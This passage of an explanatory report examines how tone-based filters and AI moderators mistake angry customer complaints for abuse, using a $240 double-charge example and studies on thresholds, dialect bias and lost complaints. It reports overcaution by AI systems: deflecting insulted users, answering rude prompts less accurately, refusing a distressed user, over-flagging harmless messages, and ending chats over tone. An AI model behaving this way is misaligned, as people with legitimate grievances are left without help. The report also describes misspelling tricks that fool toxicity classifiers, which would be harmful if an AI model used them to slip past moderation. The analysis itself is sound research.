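# Tone-based safety filters and the suppression of legitimate user anger and complaints

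## What tone filters do and when an angry user meets one

A tone filter is any rule, classifier or trained habit that makes an AI system give a user less because of how a message sounds, regardless of what it asks for. Companies use them in chatbots, comment sections and customer-service software. Some filters stop a message before a language model processes it. Others reword the message, close the chat or lock the account.

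Suppose a shop charges a customer $240 twice for one order. She writes to its chatbot, "You charged me $240 twice. Please refund one of the charges." Nothing happens, so she writes again, angrily: "I am furious. You took $240 from me TWICE. Refund one of the charges." In her third message she swears: "This is bullshit. You charged me $240 twice. Refund one of the charges." In her fourth she insults the chatbot: "You useless piece of junk, you charged me $240 twice. Refund one of the charges." All four messages make the same request, and the shop could check any of them against the same payment record. They differ in tone, which is how a message sounds, as distinct from what it reports or requests.

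Each of these messages is a complaint, meaning an expression of dissatisfaction that expects or deserves a response, whether or not it is justified. The grievance is the wrong or failure that the complaint is about, here the second charge. Abuse is narrower than rudeness. It covers threats, degrading attacks on a person or group, and sustained cruelty that serves no request or grievance. By that definition, even the fourth message is not abuse, because its only insult is aimed at software and accompanies a request for a refund. A tone filter makes a false block when it acts against a message that is not abuse, so action against any of these four messages would be a false block.

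The example moves from calm to insulting because real conversations often seem to. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, audited 777,453 English conversations that people held with 25 models in 2023. Attempts to override a model's instructions clustered in the first message, while insults and threats built up over the session. Mistreatment of the assistant, including those override attempts, made up about 0.9% of user messages. But these users had mostly come to test and compare models, so the figure is a poor guide to mistreatment at a billing desk, where people arrive because something has already gone wrong.

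Operators give four main reasons for filtering. They want to protect other users, whom hostile comments can drive away, to spare the staff who would have to read the messages, and to protect their own reputation. Recently, some developers have also cited protecting the model itself, in case it has interests that abuse could harm.

### Scores and thresholds

Many tone filters start from a toxicity score, a number, usually from 0 to 1, that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile. In *Client-side AI to combat online toxicity*, Nalpas (2024) gives example scores from one freely available classifier. "I hate you" scores 0.92 for general toxicity and 0.16 for threat, while "I hate your garden, and I will kill your plants" scores 0.92 and 0.82. The general score estimates how likely a text is to be offensive, not how offensive it is, a distinction Chien, McKee and colleagues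 (2024) make in *Recourse for Reclamation*. Two messages can therefore have the same general score even if one is more offensive.

The operator then chooses a threshold, the score above which the system acts on a message. There is no standard value. The default in Talk, a commenting tool, is 0.8, according to Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. Chien and colleagues used 0.35 in a pilot study, setting it low so that participants would encounter the filter. A system would act on a text that scored 0.6 at the pilot's threshold but not at Talk's default.

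For most of the past decade, the best-known source of such scores has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026, *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*), and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

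This definition describes how readers react to a comment, regardless of whether the writer is right. A customer who was charged twice and a customer who misread her statement will get the same score if they use the same words. According to the service's technical documentation, quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, the score indicates how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as having a given attribute, such as toxicity.

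Hartmann and colleagues report that the service's public definition seems to require a text to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, but the instructions for the people who labelled the training data accepted either, so an angry customer's message could get the label for rudeness alone. The service also scores each text without considering its sender, its target or the conversation around it. A customer's third request would therefore score the same even if the shop had ignored the first two.

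Perspective API is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and is offering no direct help with migration. Operators who still depend on the service will need another classifier and probably new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both classifiers.

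### From the first filter to a human agent

An input classifier is often the first filter that the customer's message meets. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails to firms that build chatbots, including one for "Insults". According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the classifier rates its confidence that a message is harmful as none, low, medium or high for each category, and the operator sets the strength of the filter. Low strength blocks only high-confidence messages, medium strength also blocks medium-confidence ones, and high strength blocks low-confidence ones too. If the customer's fourth message gets a medium rating for insults, it reaches the chatbot of a shop that chose low strength, but either stricter setting blocks it before the chatbot can answer. AWS offers the same type of filter for customer messages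 in Amazon Connect, its contact-centre product, according to its *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*.

When such a filter blocks a message, the customer sees a stock reply. Infor's *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, a guide from a business-software company, gives the sample reply "Blocked due to policy violation." The accompanying technical record shows zero tokens (the units of text a model processes) going in or out, which suggests that the model never processed the message. The record includes the category that triggered the filter but has no field for what the user wanted. Unless the shop stores the original message elsewhere and an employee reads it, no one will act on the refund request.

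Operators don't have to block the messages a filter detects. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes a setting that makes the filter report what it detects and take no action. A chatbot vendor's help page, *Denied content (harmful categories)*, describes two other options. The chatbot can switch to a part of its script written for such messages, or the system can flag the message and let the chatbot continue as normal, so the customer gets her answer and the shop still has a record of the insult.

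Even if a message passes the classifier, the model itself may deflect it. Developers train models to decline some requests, and a model may learn to answer an insult with a line about respectful language and nothing about the refund. It is hard to say how often this happens to people with complaints. Refusals of every kind made up less than 3% of responses in the chat logs that *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) tested models that wrote replies to hateful posts, and only a model from Cohere refused at all. It refused at most 0.9% of the inputs in one dataset and was particularly sensitive to sexist slurs. Neither study looked at customers with complaints, but both suggest that outright refusal over a swear word is fairly rare.

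A model may also answer an angry user, but less well. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared GPT, Gemini and Llama models on exam-style tasks in subjects such as philosophy and law. In 27 of 36 comparisons, the models were more accurate with neutral or very polite prompts than with very rude ones. One of the statistically significant gaps, for Llama on professional law, was 1.93 percentage points, while Gemini showed no significant effect on any task. Accuracy doesn't always rise steadily with politeness. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a review of such tests, cites earlier work with eight levels of politeness in which GPT-4's lowest and highest accuracy came at neighbouring levels. It also warns practitioners against assuming that tone makes no difference. These results come from exam questions and may not apply to something like a billing dispute. If they do, a customer who got a slightly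 worse answer for being rude would have no way of knowing, and filter logs wouldn't show it because no filter acted.

An output filter checks the model's reply instead of the customer's message. If the reply scores above the threshold, the system withholds it and shows a default line, such as "I can't talk about that", an example from Chien and colleagues. The customer's tone can still affect the result indirectly. If she asks the chatbot to write up her complaint for the billing team and it quotes her word for word, including "bullshit", the draft may fail the check even though the model did what she asked. In the pilot by Chien and colleagues, a fixed threshold triggered the filter an average of 4.8 times per conversation, although the low threshold and the chosen topic, identity, will have raised that number. The customer's own message normally stays in the transcript at this stage, but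 she cannot tell from the default line whether anyone will act on it.

With softening, the message still arrives, but in altered form. Language IO, a translation company, sells an add-on for customer-service chats between people who do not share a language. Its *Toxicity Shield Overview & Configuration* (2026) describes what happens when the translation of a customer's message scores too far above the operator's chosen tolerance. The software hides the translation behind an icon or, if the operator has switched this on, shows the human agent a milder version written by a language model. Only the agent sees the warning markers, so the customer has no sign that "This is bullshit" may have reached the agent as something gentler. When an agent's own message scores too high, the software holds it back, tells the agent so and invites a rewrite. The customer's complaint has a good chance of surviving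 softening, since the milder version can keep the two charges and the refund request, but it may lose how angry she was and how long she had been waiting.

Some systems prompt writers to soften their own text. Talk warns commenters whose text scores above the threshold and gives them a chance to reword it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a human moderator, who can publish or reject it. If a billing desk copied this design, a person would at least look at every message its filter held back.

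Conversation ending means that a model or system closes a chat so the user can't continue it. Anthropic introduced this in its consumer chat apps with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare. The company tells Claude to end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when a user asks for it. Four messages about a double charge should fall far short of that standard. When Claude ends a chat, the user sees the notice "Claude has ended this chat" with buttons to start a new chat or give feedback, and can also edit earlier messages to branch off from the closed conversation. If a shop built a cruder version into its own chatbot, triggered by a score, the chatbot could close the chat with the refund still outstanding. The complaint would remain in the transcript, but the customer would have to start again, and the shop's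 staff might not know that she had left without an answer.

An account restriction affects more than a single chat. An earlier version of Anthropic's usage policy listed a warning, a change to the product's safety settings, and suspension of access as possible responses to a violation. The current Usage Policy also applies to the end users of other companies' products that integrate Claude, so it can cover a shop's customer who has never opened an account with Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts between July and December 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind, so it is difficult to tell how often tone leads to a restriction. Anthropic has since added a rule against sustained cruelty toward its models, though Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the rule is mainly enforced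 by ending the chat and that the policy does not explicitly mention bans. For the double-charged customer, a restriction by the shop would be the worst outcome so far. She would see a notice or a failed login, and she could lose her order history and the support chat along with the account. The company would have a record of her violation, but perhaps not of her complaint about the $240.

The last stage is the handover to a human. Anthropic's own customer support is a working example. The user picks an issue from a list and gives details to a support bot called Fin, which passes the issue to the support team if it needs further investigation. Anthropic says the team's reply appears in the same conversation and also arrives by email. The complaint then has a written record and a person responsible for answering it, and the issue triggers the handover, whatever the customer's tone. A shop could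 also use tone as a trigger and send angry customers to staff sooner. Either way, the bot can't pass on the fourth message if an input classifier has already stopped it.

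## How filters mistake anger for abuse, and whose anger they misread

Developers train a toxicity classifier on a large collection of comments that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores come close to the labels. They don't teach it what a refund is, or how a customer who paid twice for one order differs from a bully. Many of its mistakes about angry people come from the labels and from the words that tend to appear in comments with a given label.

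### How a classifier learns to react to swear words

Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) built a fairly typical classifier in *RECAST*. They took BERT, a general-purpose language model, and trained it further on 312,735 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. The comments came from a public Jigsaw dataset, based on the data behind Perspective API, in which people had marked which comments were toxic. During training, the model scores a comment, and a program measures how far the score is from the human label and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the gap. After many rounds, the model can score comments that nobody has labelled.

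This procedure favours anything that predicts the label. If most training comments containing "idiot" are labelled toxic, a model that gives a high score whenever the word appears will usually be right, and the occasional harmless use will add little to its error. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning it works on the training data without capturing what the label was supposed to record.

Ordinary accuracy figures can hide a classifier's reliance on particular words. On a benchmark drawn from the same dataset, the classifier in *RECAST* scored toxic comments higher than non-toxic ones in about 98% of pairs. But the dataset mostly contains open insults built on words like "stupid", so a model that relies on such words will do well on it.

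The way researchers collect comments can make this worse. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used set of 24,783 tweets whose creators started by searching for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database. Labellers judged only 4,163 of the tweets (about 17%) to be neither hateful nor offensive. A model trained on that set therefore has few examples of harmless uses of those terms.

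Human labellers can mistake profanity for anger too. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, found "Hot damn" and "A-fucking-men! :)" among the comments labelled as anger in a Google dataset. Surge AI blames labellers who aren't fluent in English and react to profanity. It sells labelling by native speakers, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the labels are plainly wrong.

Older tests of Perspective API, a model trained this way, show that negating an insult could barely change its toxicity score, while a deliberate misspelling could sharply lower it. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes an experiment in which "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. Putting a full stop inside the word "idiots" in another sentence cut its score from 90% to 15%. Such a filter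 could flag a customer who writes "I'm not calling your staff idiots, but you charged me twice" and miss a practised troll who disguises the insult. Negation remained a problem after that version of the model, and *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) was still testing add-ons to protect the service against negated sentences.

Rewording has a large effect on the score if it removes the swear words. Surge AI's "Holy shit. This album is fucking amazing!" scored 0.93, and "Holy cow. This album is amazing" scored 0.25. The company then collected 500 social media posts with harmless profanity and 500 with toxic profanity. Perspective API scored 61% of the harmless posts and 87% of the toxic ones above 0.9. The scores partly distinguished the two groups, but a filter that blocked scores above 0.9 would have stopped most of the harmless posts.

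The comments in *RECAST* are closer to customer-service complaints. Fifty participants edited comments that labellers had marked as toxic or that Twitter had hidden behind a warning about offensive content. One of the comments labelled toxic was "HELLO HOW DO I GET SOMEBODY TO FIX SHIT AROUND HERE?" The researchers asked participants to imagine that its writer had urgent work to do and was held up by technical faults. They invented that background because the dataset has none, but even without it the comment is a request for help that insults nobody. People had labelled it toxic, so a classifier that matched its labellers perfectly would still flag it. In another comment labelled toxic, the writer complained about stupidity on the site while consoling a frustrated colleague. Twitter's filter had hidden a football fan's reply that began "Lol what rubbish!"

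Participants edited some comments by hand and others with a tool that displayed the score and highlighted the words that influenced it. Several worked out that single words affected the score more than the comment's meaning did. One participant tried a sentence beginning "I love this motherfucker, I'd take a bullet for him", which scored 100%, and then "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow", which scored 2%.

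The classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments participants had edited by hand, but only 2.4% of those edited with the tool. Yet human raters generally found the hand-edited comments less toxic. People who could see the score had learned to satisfy the classifier, but not necessarily to be civil. If customers learn to do this at a billing desk, more of their complaints will get through, but the scores will become a worse guide to who is being abusive.

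### Language models as moderators

With Perspective API about to close, many platforms are replacing classifiers like it with language models. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model decides whether a message breaks it. In principle, a shop could write that swearing in a complaint is allowed. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest this works better with some models than with others.

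In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, also small, flagged only 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Two OpenAI models made fewer errors overall. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 6% of harmless items and missed 25% of harmful ones, and GPT-5.4-mini flagged 10% and missed 19%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and the items were not customer complaints, so the figures are little guide to how a filter would perform at any particular billing desk. They are still evidence against the idea that language models overreact in general, since some overreact badly while others are more likely to let harm through.

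Models don't always apply the written policy they are given. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models narrow criteria and found that they sometimes fell back on "broad safety heuristics" instead, flagging inoffensive content and blocking requests that merely mentioned a harmful procedure. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that researchers commonly blame offensive words for such false alarms and have paid little attention to biases beyond individual words. A model that no longer reacts to "bullshit" might therefore still react to another feature of an angry message, such as its subject.

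There is also evidence that not every classifier has had trouble with profanity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) revisits a 2021 test of four hate-speech detectors, two of them commercial. The detectors handled harmless profanity, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. They did much worse on slurs used among members of the targeted group, with accuracies between roughly 18% and 40%.

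Much of the apparent conflict with Surge AI's result may come from what the tools were designed to measure. The hate-speech detectors were meant to identify attacks on groups, while Perspective API estimated whether a comment was rude or likely to drive people away. If so, an operator who wants to stop abuse but not swearing should choose a classifier for hate or threats rather than one for general toxicity. A complaint like "This is bullshit. You charged me $240 twice" would then be more likely to get through.

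### Why a fairly accurate filter can still block many complaints

The harm from a given error rate depends on how common abuse is. In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot handles 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive and 8,000 are angry complaints without abuse. Its filter catches 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 10% of the complaints. For simplicity, the example assumes that the filter flags none of the other 91,000.

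The filter then acts on 900 abusive conversations and 800 complaints. That makes 1,700 conversations, of which 47% are complaints.

That 47% comes from how far angry complaints outnumber abuse, not from the filter itself. If the company tested the filter on equal numbers of abusive messages and angry complaints, nine out of ten flags would be correct. In use, there are eight complaints for every abusive conversation, so the small share of complaints it flags is nearly as many conversations as the large share of abuse it flags. The filter's record would also get worse when the company wronged more of its customers. If a billing fault doubled the number of angry complaints to 16,000, the same filter would flag 1,600 of them, and complaints would make up 64% of its actions.

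The simplifying assumption also makes the filter look more accurate than it is. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the remaining 91,000 conversations, it would add 910 false blocks, and only about a third of the conversations it blocked would contain abuse.

Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more legitimate complaints. The error rates in the table are also invented, but this pattern is typical.

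| Threshold | Abusive conversations caught | Complaints wrongly flagged | Complaints as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 700 (70%) | 240 (3%) | 26% |
| Middle | 900 (90%) | 800 (10%) | 47% |
| Lower | 970 (97%) | 2,000 (25%) | 67% |

As the threshold drops, the filter blocks many more complaints for each extra case of abuse it catches. Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the middle one catches 200 more abusive conversations and blocks 560 more complaints, or about three for each extra case. Lowering it again catches only 70 more abusive conversations and blocks another 1,200 complaints, or about 17 for each extra case. An operator who looks only at the share of abuse caught will see it improve from 90% to 97% and may not notice the additional blocked complaints.

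Measured error rates give similar results. If GPT-5.4-mini made errors in this invented company at the rates Hu found, it would flag 806 abusive conversations and 776 complaints, so 49% of its flags would be complaints. At Llama-3.1-8B's rates, 88% would be complaints. Most of Hu's harmless items were not angry, so the models might wrongly flag real complaints more often than this.

An operator can't work out these shares from the scores alone. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API's scores don't correspond to how common toxicity is or how much labellers agree on it. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing it. An operator therefore has to count errors on its own customers' messages, and repeat the count when the model changes. Some designs avoid using a single threshold for everyone. For example, Chien and colleagues let users choose, within limits, which flagged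 phrases to allow.

### What toxicity scores do in real chats

The scores look better in real chat logs, although these logs contain few complaints. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) studied conversations from 2023, probably from the same collection that Zeng and colleagues later audited for mistreatment. The collection included scores from OpenAI's moderation service. Schneider and colleagues read a random sample of 500 conversations in which at least one message had scored 0.25 or more.

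The researchers disagreed with the service's assessment in 8% of the conversations. In 4.6%, they found a plain error, such as a high toxicity score for a programmer who asked how to "remove these children", meaning elements of a web page. The other 3.4% depended on context. For example, one user had accused Japan of severe discrimination against women, which the researchers thought was not necessarily harassment if it was true.

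The 8% error rate is far below the 47% in the invented example, but the two figures measure different things. Many people in these logs were seeking sexual or violent material, so a high score was often correct. The researchers also counted a score as correct whenever the message was toxic, even if its writer was angry about a real failure. Every message in their separate category for emotional reactions came from a user who was upset with the model, usually because it had refused a request or given a poor answer. One user swore at the model after it offered some sample code. A high toxicity score is correct for such a message, but a filter that blocks the message because of that score has still made a false block.

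These cases also suggest how a filter could make its own problem worse. A model refuses a harmless request, the user swears at it, and the swearing raises that message's score. If the system then ends the chat, its log will show an abusive user, and anyone reviewing it may miss the original refusal.

Schneider and colleagues go further and write that assistants such as ChatGPT "commonly refuse to answer user requests, based on toxicity scores computed automatically". Their study doesn't establish this, because the conversations came mostly from small models with relatively little moderation, and the researchers did not test whether a higher score made a refusal more likely. A commercial assistant may also refuse because of its training, without any toxicity score. The study does show that moderation scores can be wrong about harmless messages, but how often those errors lead to refusals is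 unknown.

### Who gets misread

These errors affect some groups more than others. The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, though not all, and not in every setting. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective API gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. Speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

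Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such gaps in two large sets of labelled tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, using an existing model trained on 60 million tweets with location data and census figures. In both sets, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive", with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

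They then trained a classifier on each set and tested it on tweets not used in training. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in English associated with white writers. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on English associated with white writers (87.5%). Presumably, labellers had marked so many tweets in African American English as offensive that a classifier could score well by doing the same.

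The researchers calculated these figures by treating the human labels as correct, so the figures leave out harmless tweets that the labellers had misread. To get around this, they also ran the classifiers on two other collections of tweets. In one, 4,132 people had reported their own race, and the classifiers were 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African American authors as offensive. The researchers state that this comparison assumes the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

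The most useful result for anyone who commissions labels is that workers rated the same tweets differently when they were told more about who had probably written them. Paid workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings for each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the writer's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers who saw only the tweet answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% with the dialect shown and 30.1% with the prompt about race. When the question was whether the tweet offended the workers themselves, only the prompt about race had a significant effect. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, a classifier trained on the new labels would learn something different.

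Later studies have mostly found the same bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found it in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a popular open toxicity model and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average. A filter that applies the same threshold to everyone will therefore treat speakers of the two dialects differently.

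The bias can also enter an assistant that has no toxicity filter. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which scores possible answers so that training can favour the better ones. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on African American Language, often preferred the mainstream version of a text, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect. This gap is much smaller than those Sap and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Hu found fewer false alarms in some of the newest moderation models but did not compare dialects, so it is unclear whether these models have closed the gap.

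Reclaimed slurs, which a group has taken over from its abusers and now uses with pride or affection, are a harder case. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight moderation systems and general-purpose models 300 posts containing one of three slurs. They compared the results with judgments from members of the groups that the slurs target, using a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, and almost every system did worse than chance on the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

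Adding written definitions to the prompt helped GPT-4o and some other models but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. Better results did not always mean better judgment. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, just gave lower scores to everything, including hostile uses. A shop that rewrites its policy to protect angry customers could likewise block fewer complaints but let more abuse through.

Part of the poor agreement may come from the human judgments the systems were compared with. The posts and judgments are from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), in which 21 members of the targeted communities labelled the posts. The labellers often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. No system could agree closely with a group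 that disagreed this much. The result also gives less reason to hope that hiring labellers from the affected group will settle which messages are harmless.

Chance and colleagues also found that, for two of the three slurs, Perspective API's scores matched the labellers' decisions better when the labellers assumed the author was an outsider. A filter that processes only the text can't determine whether that assumption is true. Filters have the same difficulty with the joking insults that some queer communities use among themselves. Sabadin and colleagues cite a study in which a toxicity service rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

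There is little evidence on how filters treat people writing in a second language. Wright and colleagues suggest that less fluent writers may unknowingly use words that others find toxic, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Research on first languages has mostly looked at the people who label training data. Chance and colleagues cite work in which classifiers performed differently depending on the labellers' first language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages and compared them with native speakers on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that looked alike. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells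 safety software, and the test did not cover complaints written in imperfect English. The results still suggest caution about using an English threshold for customers who write in other languages.

People in distress can also trigger filters, because they may mention self-harm or violence. When Schneider and colleagues told a version of ChatGPT that they felt lonely and wanted to hurt themselves, and asked it to "Cheer me up or just chat with me", it refused. That was one prompt in 2024, and current models may respond differently. In *Safety-Flag*, two of the small models flagged a harmless statement a person had made about themselves. Neither result shows how often this happens, but the possible harm is serious enough that an operator should test such messages separately and not rely on an average over all users.

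### When a filter harms the groups it should protect

Operators often justify filters as protection for people who receive a lot of abuse online, but the evidence on dialect suggests that filters can harm those same people. If a classifier learns to associate a group's ordinary speech with hostility, it will block members of that group from sending messages that other people could have sent freely. It may also block their complaints about abuse, since someone reporting a racist message may quote it or sound furious. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2019 that these systems could do the most harm to the groups that abusers most often target.

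One argument for keeping filters is that unfiltered hostility falls on the same people whose anger filters misread. In the survey for *RECAST*, 16% of non-white respondents said they always noticed toxic language online, compared with 4% of white respondents. Among respondents who were not men, 52% said it affected their offline lives badly, compared with 20% of men. The survey is weak evidence because only about a quarter of its 100 respondents were non-white, so the 16% is about four people. The figures by gender also don't fit the survey's overall result of 43%, since a sample with 66% men should have produced about 31%. But the claim that some groups receive more abuse does not depend on this survey, and it means that removing filters altogether would also harm people.

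Sabadin and colleagues accept both points. They argue that both failures occur because systems judge harm by a message's form rather than by what it does. A polite request to keep a conversation secret can be part of grooming a child, and a filter that looks for hostile words will miss it. In their tests, one system both flagged the most harmless messages and missed the most harmful ones in the same language. Raising the threshold to avoid wrongly flagging a dialect's speakers would also leave them less protected from abuse in that dialect. On this view, the groups benefit only if the system gets better at telling abuse from harmless messages that resemble it, which changing the threshold cannot achieve.

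The strength of the reply depends on where the filter operates. In a public comment section, other people read whatever the filter lets through, and some of them may belong to the groups under attack. In a private chat between a customer and a shop's bot, no other customer sees the message. An employee may see it later, and racist abuse of that employee would be a good reason to act. But "You useless piece of junk, you charged me $240 twice" attacks no person or group, so blocking it protects hardly anyone, and the harm falls more heavily on customers whose way of writing the classifier already misreads.

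## What is lost when a complaint is blocked

A customer who is unhappy with a company can stop buying from it or tell it what went wrong. In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2016), Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman point out that economists have studied voice far less than exit, because they expect markets to discipline firms that perform badly.

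A tone filter can turn voice (complaining) into exit (leaving). The customer whom a shop charged $240 twice chose voice when she wrote to its chatbot. If a filter blocks her angry messages, they become a suppressed complaint, meaning one that never gets a substantive answer because of its tone. She is still $240 short and now has reason to think that complaining to this shop is useless. She may phone, or ask her bank to reverse the charge. She may also just shop elsewhere, and then the shop's records will show that she stopped ordering but not why.

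Hirschman came to the idea while trying to explain why the Nigerian railways competed so badly with trucks. His answer, quoted in The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman*, was that the railways had lost "the most aroused and potentially most vocal customers" to trucks, who were the people most likely to press for improvement. A tone filter can have a similar effect even if nobody leaves, because it is most likely to silence the customers with the strongest feelings.

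Some customers can't leave a firm that blocks their complaints. Gans and colleagues built a model which predicts that customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, where they have few firms to choose from. If the only broadband supplier in a town blocks a customer's complaint, she can't switch to another. She will keep paying, so the problem won't show up in the supplier's sales figures.

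### How many people complain at all

Even without a filter, most companies hear about only some of their failures. CCMC, a customer-service consultancy, surveyed 1,026 American households for its *2020 National Customer Rage Study* and found that 28% of those with a problem had not complained about their most serious one. Istanbulluoglou et al., in *Beyond Exit and Voice*, put the silent share at half and say it has not changed since the 1970s. CCMC's figure may be lower because it asked about the worst problem of the year, which people are presumably more likely to complain about than an ordinary one.

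Some customers who have a problem never complain, and a filter blocks some of the complaints that others make. If it blocked 15% of them, the company would learn of about 61 in every 100 problems, based on CCMC's figure for how many customers complain. If only half of customers complained, it would learn of 42 or 43.

Anger is normal among people with a problem. In CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025), 77% of customers reported a problem in the past year. Of those, 64% felt rage about it and 50% raised their voice, the highest share so far. "Rage" is a strong word here, since CCMC's 2020 survey applied it to anyone who was "very" or "extremely" upset, and many very upset people write politely. Still, strong feeling is usual among the people whose messages a complaints filter screens.

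More of these complaints now arrive as text, which a classifier can screen. *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* (AZ Big Media, 2025) reports that in CCMC's 2025 online survey of 1,000 Americans, 45% of customers complained mainly through digital channels and 33% by phone. The article also gives some idea of what customers stood to lose. Among those with a problem, 45% reported losing money, $1,008 on average, and 59% said the problem had wasted their time, a full day on average.

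A customer who gets past a block by trying again has still had to make an extra effort. Complainants in the 2020 survey contacted the company an average of 2.9 times. Of those who needed one contact, 43% were satisfied, compared with 24% of those who needed six or more. Difficult problems take more contacts and are harder to solve, so the extra contacts probably don't account for the whole difference. But a block adds a contact even if the problem was easy to solve.

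### What a good answer is worth to the company

Service recovery is what an organisation does to put a failure right, such as offering a refund, repair, explanation or apology. A suppressed complaint gets none of these, so research on recovery gives a rough measure of what the company loses.

CCMC found that in 2020, customers who complained and were satisfied were 12 percentage points more loyal than those who had a problem but didn't complain, while dissatisfied complainants were 22 points less loyal. CCMC counted complainants as dissatisfied if the company had taken no action, which would include most customers whose complaints are blocked. If the comparison holds for them, a company that invites complaints and then filters them out loses more loyalty than if those customers had never written.

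In the original study, done for the White House in 1976, even dissatisfied complainants were 9 points more loyal than silent customers. The fall from +9 to −22 may partly reflect slight differences in the answer categories the two surveys used. Neither comparison shows that the company's response caused the difference in loyalty, because customers with worse problems may be both harder to satisfy and more likely to leave.

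CCMC's best-known figure is unsuitable for estimating the cost of a filter. Its 2025 study estimated that poor complaint handling put $596 billion of revenue at risk. The equivalent figure in 2020 was $494 billion, which CCMC calculated by multiplying the average cost of the product or service behind people's worst problem by the number of households with a problem. That total includes purchases by customers who got their money back and stayed.

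Some people in the service industry believe that customers end up happier when a company fixes a problem well than if nothing had gone wrong. Researchers call this the service recovery paradox. If the effect were reliable, a company could worry less about wrongly blocking complaints, because it could apologise later and leave customers happier than if it had not blocked them.

de Matos, Henrique and Rossi (2007), in *Service Recovery Paradox*, tested the idea with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They found 21 studies with 24 separate samples. Some of these compared customers who had received a very good recovery with customers who had experienced no failure, and others measured the same customers before and after. The researchers converted each result to a correlation, where a positive number supports the paradox and zero means no difference. They excluded one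 sample because it was so large that it would have swamped the rest.

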